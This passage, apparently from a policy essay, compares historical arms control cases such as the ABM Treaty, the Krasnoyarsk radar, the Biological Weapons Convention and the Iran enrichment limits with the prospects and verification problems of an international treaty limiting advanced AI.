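A 1974 protocol to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty cut the number of areas each country could defend from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished its own in North Dakota in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

In the earlier example, a shield of 300 interceptors could stop all 280 warheads that survived a first strike. With the 100 that the protocol allowed, at least 180 would get through, so the attacker would gain little by building all 100.

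Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other equipment, without inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal anything from it. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* says this was the first treaty to forbid such interference. A joint commission met at least twice a year to discuss suspected violations.

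Satellites were enough to verify the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it restricted the enormous radars that a national missile shield needs. Interceptors are fairly small, but the radars take years to build, so restricting them gave each side years of warning before the other could have a working shield.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American intelligence found the Soviet Union building a 30-storey radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a radar deep inland could also help direct interceptors. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

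In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the Krasnoyarsk radar faced across Soviet territory and contradicted the ABM Treaty. The Soviets seem to have chosen the site for convenience. A legal site with the same coverage would have been in the far north-east of Siberia, where the climate would have made the station very hard to build and run, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk*. Arms Control Wonk (2019) reports that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave his American counterpart much the same explanation in September 1989.

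Washington could not be sure of this at the time. In 1988 it demanded that Moscow dismantle the radar and said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until it did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Moscow tried to get something in return, such as an American promise to keep to the treaty for nine or ten more years. In October 1989 Shevardnadze gave up and told the Soviet parliament that the station violated the treaty. Workers began taking it down the following spring.

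The United States caught the violation and, after about seven years, got it reversed without force because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons more than he wanted the radar. The delay was tolerable because one illegal radar could not protect the Soviet Union without a great many interceptors, which the Americans would also have seen. Nobody would have seven years to argue about an intelligence recursion. While it lasted, the violation also strengthened the Reagan administration's case for pressing ahead with its own missile defences, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*.

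### The American withdrawal and Golden Dome

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended legally and openly. Either party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying the United States needed protection against missiles from hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and a few days later builders broke ground in Alaska on a site the treaty would have banned, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

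The arms race that McNamara had feared did not follow at once. In May 2002, after Bush had given notice of the withdrawal, he and Vladimir Putin agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads by about two-thirds, and New START lowered the limit again in 2010. The system in Alaska was too small to threaten Russia's deterrent, but Putin later presented new weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. The Congressional Budget Office's version of Golden Dome would put 7,800 interceptors in orbit. The 1974 protocol allowed only 100 interceptors, and the treaty banned even testing them in orbit.

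The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty held for three decades between enemies. It did much less to limit offensive weapons, and both sides kept fitting missiles with multiple warheads during the 1970s. It ended because the United States wanted missile defences against threats other than Russia. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI could fail for a similar reason, if either decided it needed the forbidden systems against terrorists or a third country.

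### Three less successful bans

The Baruch Plan of 1946 came closest to what supporters of an AI ban now want. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would carry out inspections, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would hand over its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan stalled, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

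Much of this dispute was about who had to go first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the United States still had the only bombs. China might see an AI treaty the same way if the treaty froze research while American companies were ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that governments first build the means to halt AI and decide later whether to use them. That would put off the argument about who stops first, though accepting the required inspections would be a concession.

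The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was easy to sign because it had no system for checking compliance. Richard Nixon had already given up American germ weapons in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

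The Soviet Union violated both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which were signed in 1972. Satellites could photograph the radar that broke the first treaty, but the laboratories that broke the second looked like ordinary ones from above. A ban on AI capabilities would raise both kinds of verification problem, because data centres are at least as conspicuous as the radar and algorithms are easier to hide than anthrax.

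START II, which the American and Russian presidents signed in January 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the weapons that create the strongest incentive to strike first. It never came into force. Russia's parliament delayed approval until 2000 and then made it conditional on the United States approving a set of 1997 agreements about the ABM Treaty. The Clinton administration had been holding those agreements back until Russia approved START II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000). The Senate never voted on them. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II. The United States still reduced its silo missiles to one warhead each, while Russia built new missiles with several.

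### Uranium enrichment and breakout time

Unlike these cases, uranium enrichment shows how to draw a line inside a technology that people also want for peaceful purposes. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which centrifuges remove to enrich the material. The same machines can make fuel for power stations, at 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, or material for weapons, at about 90 per cent.

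Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 is done by the time it reaches 20 per cent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. If none of those seven are lost, the plant has to remove 965 of the other 993 atoms to reach 20 per cent, leaving 28. It then has to remove only 27 more to reach 90 per cent.

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units. If a plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 193 units. The plant has done about 174 of them, or nine-tenths of the work, by the time the uranium is enriched to 20 per cent.

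Breakout time is the remaining enrichment work divided by the plant's annual capacity. Suppose a bomb needs 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and a plant can do 5,000 units of work a year. Starting from natural uranium, each kilogram takes 193 units, so the bomb takes about 4,800 units, or nearly a year. The table gives the times from higher starting enrichment levels, assuming the state has enough material at that level and loses no time rearranging its centrifuges.

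| Starting level | Typical use | Share of the work already done | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | None | 12 months |
| 4% | Power station fuel | 66% | 4 months |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | Very few civilian uses | 98% | 8 days |

Turning the material into a working bomb takes longer, usually months at least.

The 2015 agreement with Iran was based on this arithmetic. It capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms, and it limited the number of centrifuges. Together these limits raised Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The agreement also restricted research on better centrifuges, for much the same reason that MIRI wants to restrict research on better algorithms. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, after the United States left the agreement. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms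 of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

International inspectors kept reporting the growth of Iran's stockpile, even after Iran reduced their access in 2021. The political bargain broke down even though the line was precise and the monitoring was good. The case also shows how close a state can get to a weapon through steps that each have some civilian excuse.

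Caps on training compute and on uranium enrichment both set a numerical limit on a dual-use activity. Physics determines how much work it takes to enrich uranium from 20 to 90 per cent, but nobody knows how much work separates today's AI from superintelligence, so nobody can calculate the breakout time under a given compute cap. A stolen model can also be copied, unlike stolen uranium.

### Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone

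In *Dual Use Deception*, political scientists Vaynman and Volpe use two features of a technology to explain why governments accepted inspectors in nuclear plants but not on satellites. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If that is hard, a treaty needs closer inspection. The second is how widely armies and businesses use it. If they use it everywhere, an inspector who comes to check one thing will learn about many others.

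| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyberweapons, recent drones and satellites: almost no treaties |

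States could tolerate nuclear inspections because nuclear plants are separate from other military and industrial sites. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they had no reason to fear that a visit to a reactor would reveal secrets about their tanks. Anti-satellite weapons were a harder case. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites had become important to both armed forces and businesses. The Reagan administration concluded that a ban would be impossible to verify without inspections, and that inspections would reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies like this, whose military and peaceful uses are hard to tell apart and which are widely used in both military and civilian life.

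They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. Five were in the dead zone, and only one of those produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. In another 16 cases, the technology was just as widespread but its military uses were easy to recognise. All 16 produced limits of some kind, although the victors in a war imposed a few of them on the losers.

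In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to tell which might also obtain its algorithms and training data and learn much about how the armed forces use it. They conclude that an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail.

Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable. Members might put a digital watermark in military systems or run them on separate hardware, and refuse to supply military AI to countries that did not do the same. Engineering choices have made arms control easier before. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Once the missiles were in silos,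 American intelligence could tell them from space rockets, and Washington stopped insisting on inspections. Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons, as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets threatened to cost them $600 million a year.

The cartel would do little about a civilian company that automated its own research. Vaynman and Volpe also say it could work only if a secret lead in AI were short and the first country to reach AGI gained no overwhelming advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM because they expect the opposite. The conditions that would make the cartel feasible would therefore also reduce the need for MAIM or a ban.

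The dead zone may also be less of an obstacle for AI than Vaynman and Volpe suggest. Five cases are a small sample, and their 2023 study left out technologies that improve weapons without being weapons themselves, which is how they now describe AI. MIRI's treaty would limit large training runs regardless of who carries them out or why, so inspectors would not have to make the hardest distinction, which is telling military from civilian models. They would still need to know what the chips were doing, so inspections could expose secrets unless inspectors had tools that could confirm compliance without revealing the code.

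### Why would the leader sign?

A country that gives up more than others in an arms control agreement can get something else in return. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. Iran accepted limits that no other party to the 2015 agreement had to accept, in exchange for relief from sanctions. Pimpale, who sees little reason for a leading state to sign a treaty that mainly helps its rival, goes too far in saying that arms control has worked only where the burdens were equal.

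Cases in which a state gave up an advantage it expected to be decisive are harder to find. The United States signed the ABM Treaty when it thought the Soviet Union could offset a missile shield by building more missiles. In 1946 it offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, but only at the end of a process that would have stopped anyone else from getting a bomb. The ABM Treaty is therefore a poor guide to what American leaders will do if they believe Aschenbrenner's forecast that superintelligence will make every other military obsolete. Leaders who believe that nobody could control a superintelligence would not see forgoing one as giving up an advantage.

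Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, studied how great powers respond to warnings that a technology or an environmental change threatens all of humanity. In his 2023 dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, he argued that extraordinary action depends on a consensus among the great powers, and that they often fail to reach one because each treats the danger as a matter of national security. The atomic bomb was described in many speeches of 1946 as a threat to mankind, but the governments negotiating over it also saw it as a weapon that the other side might have. AI leaders and officials also describe superintelligence, sometimes in the same speech, as both a threat to humanity and a weapon that a rival might have.

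### Which of the favourable conditions does AI meet?

Some conditions recur where limits on weapons lasted, but the cases are too few and too varied to prove which conditions a ban needs.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden thing is large and slow to build | Radars for missile defence | Yes for data centres and chip factories, no for algorithms |
| A small violation makes little difference | One radar at Krasnoyarsk | Probably for a single training run slightly over a cap, not for a recursion |
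| Each side expects the other to cancel out any gain | Missile defence in 1972 | Perhaps, while the lead is only months long |
| Inspections reveal few other secrets | Nuclear plants | No, without better tools |
| The parties do not badly want what they give up | American germ weapons | No for advanced AI in general, disputed for superintelligence |

AI comes closest to meeting the first condition, and only if a treaty focuses on hardware. Limits on chips and data centres could work somewhat like the limits on radars, because construction takes years and would give warning. Limits on research would be much closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale for nearly two decades. The MIRI draft needs both kinds of limit, because better algorithms would gradually undo a limit on hardware.

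The third condition may not last. While Chinese companies can match American models within months, leaders in Washington have some reason to think a race would gain them little, just as Nixon's officials thought a race in missile defence would. They would lose that reason if a recursion extended the American lead from months to years, so the two governments could probably reach an agreement more easily before a recursion begins.
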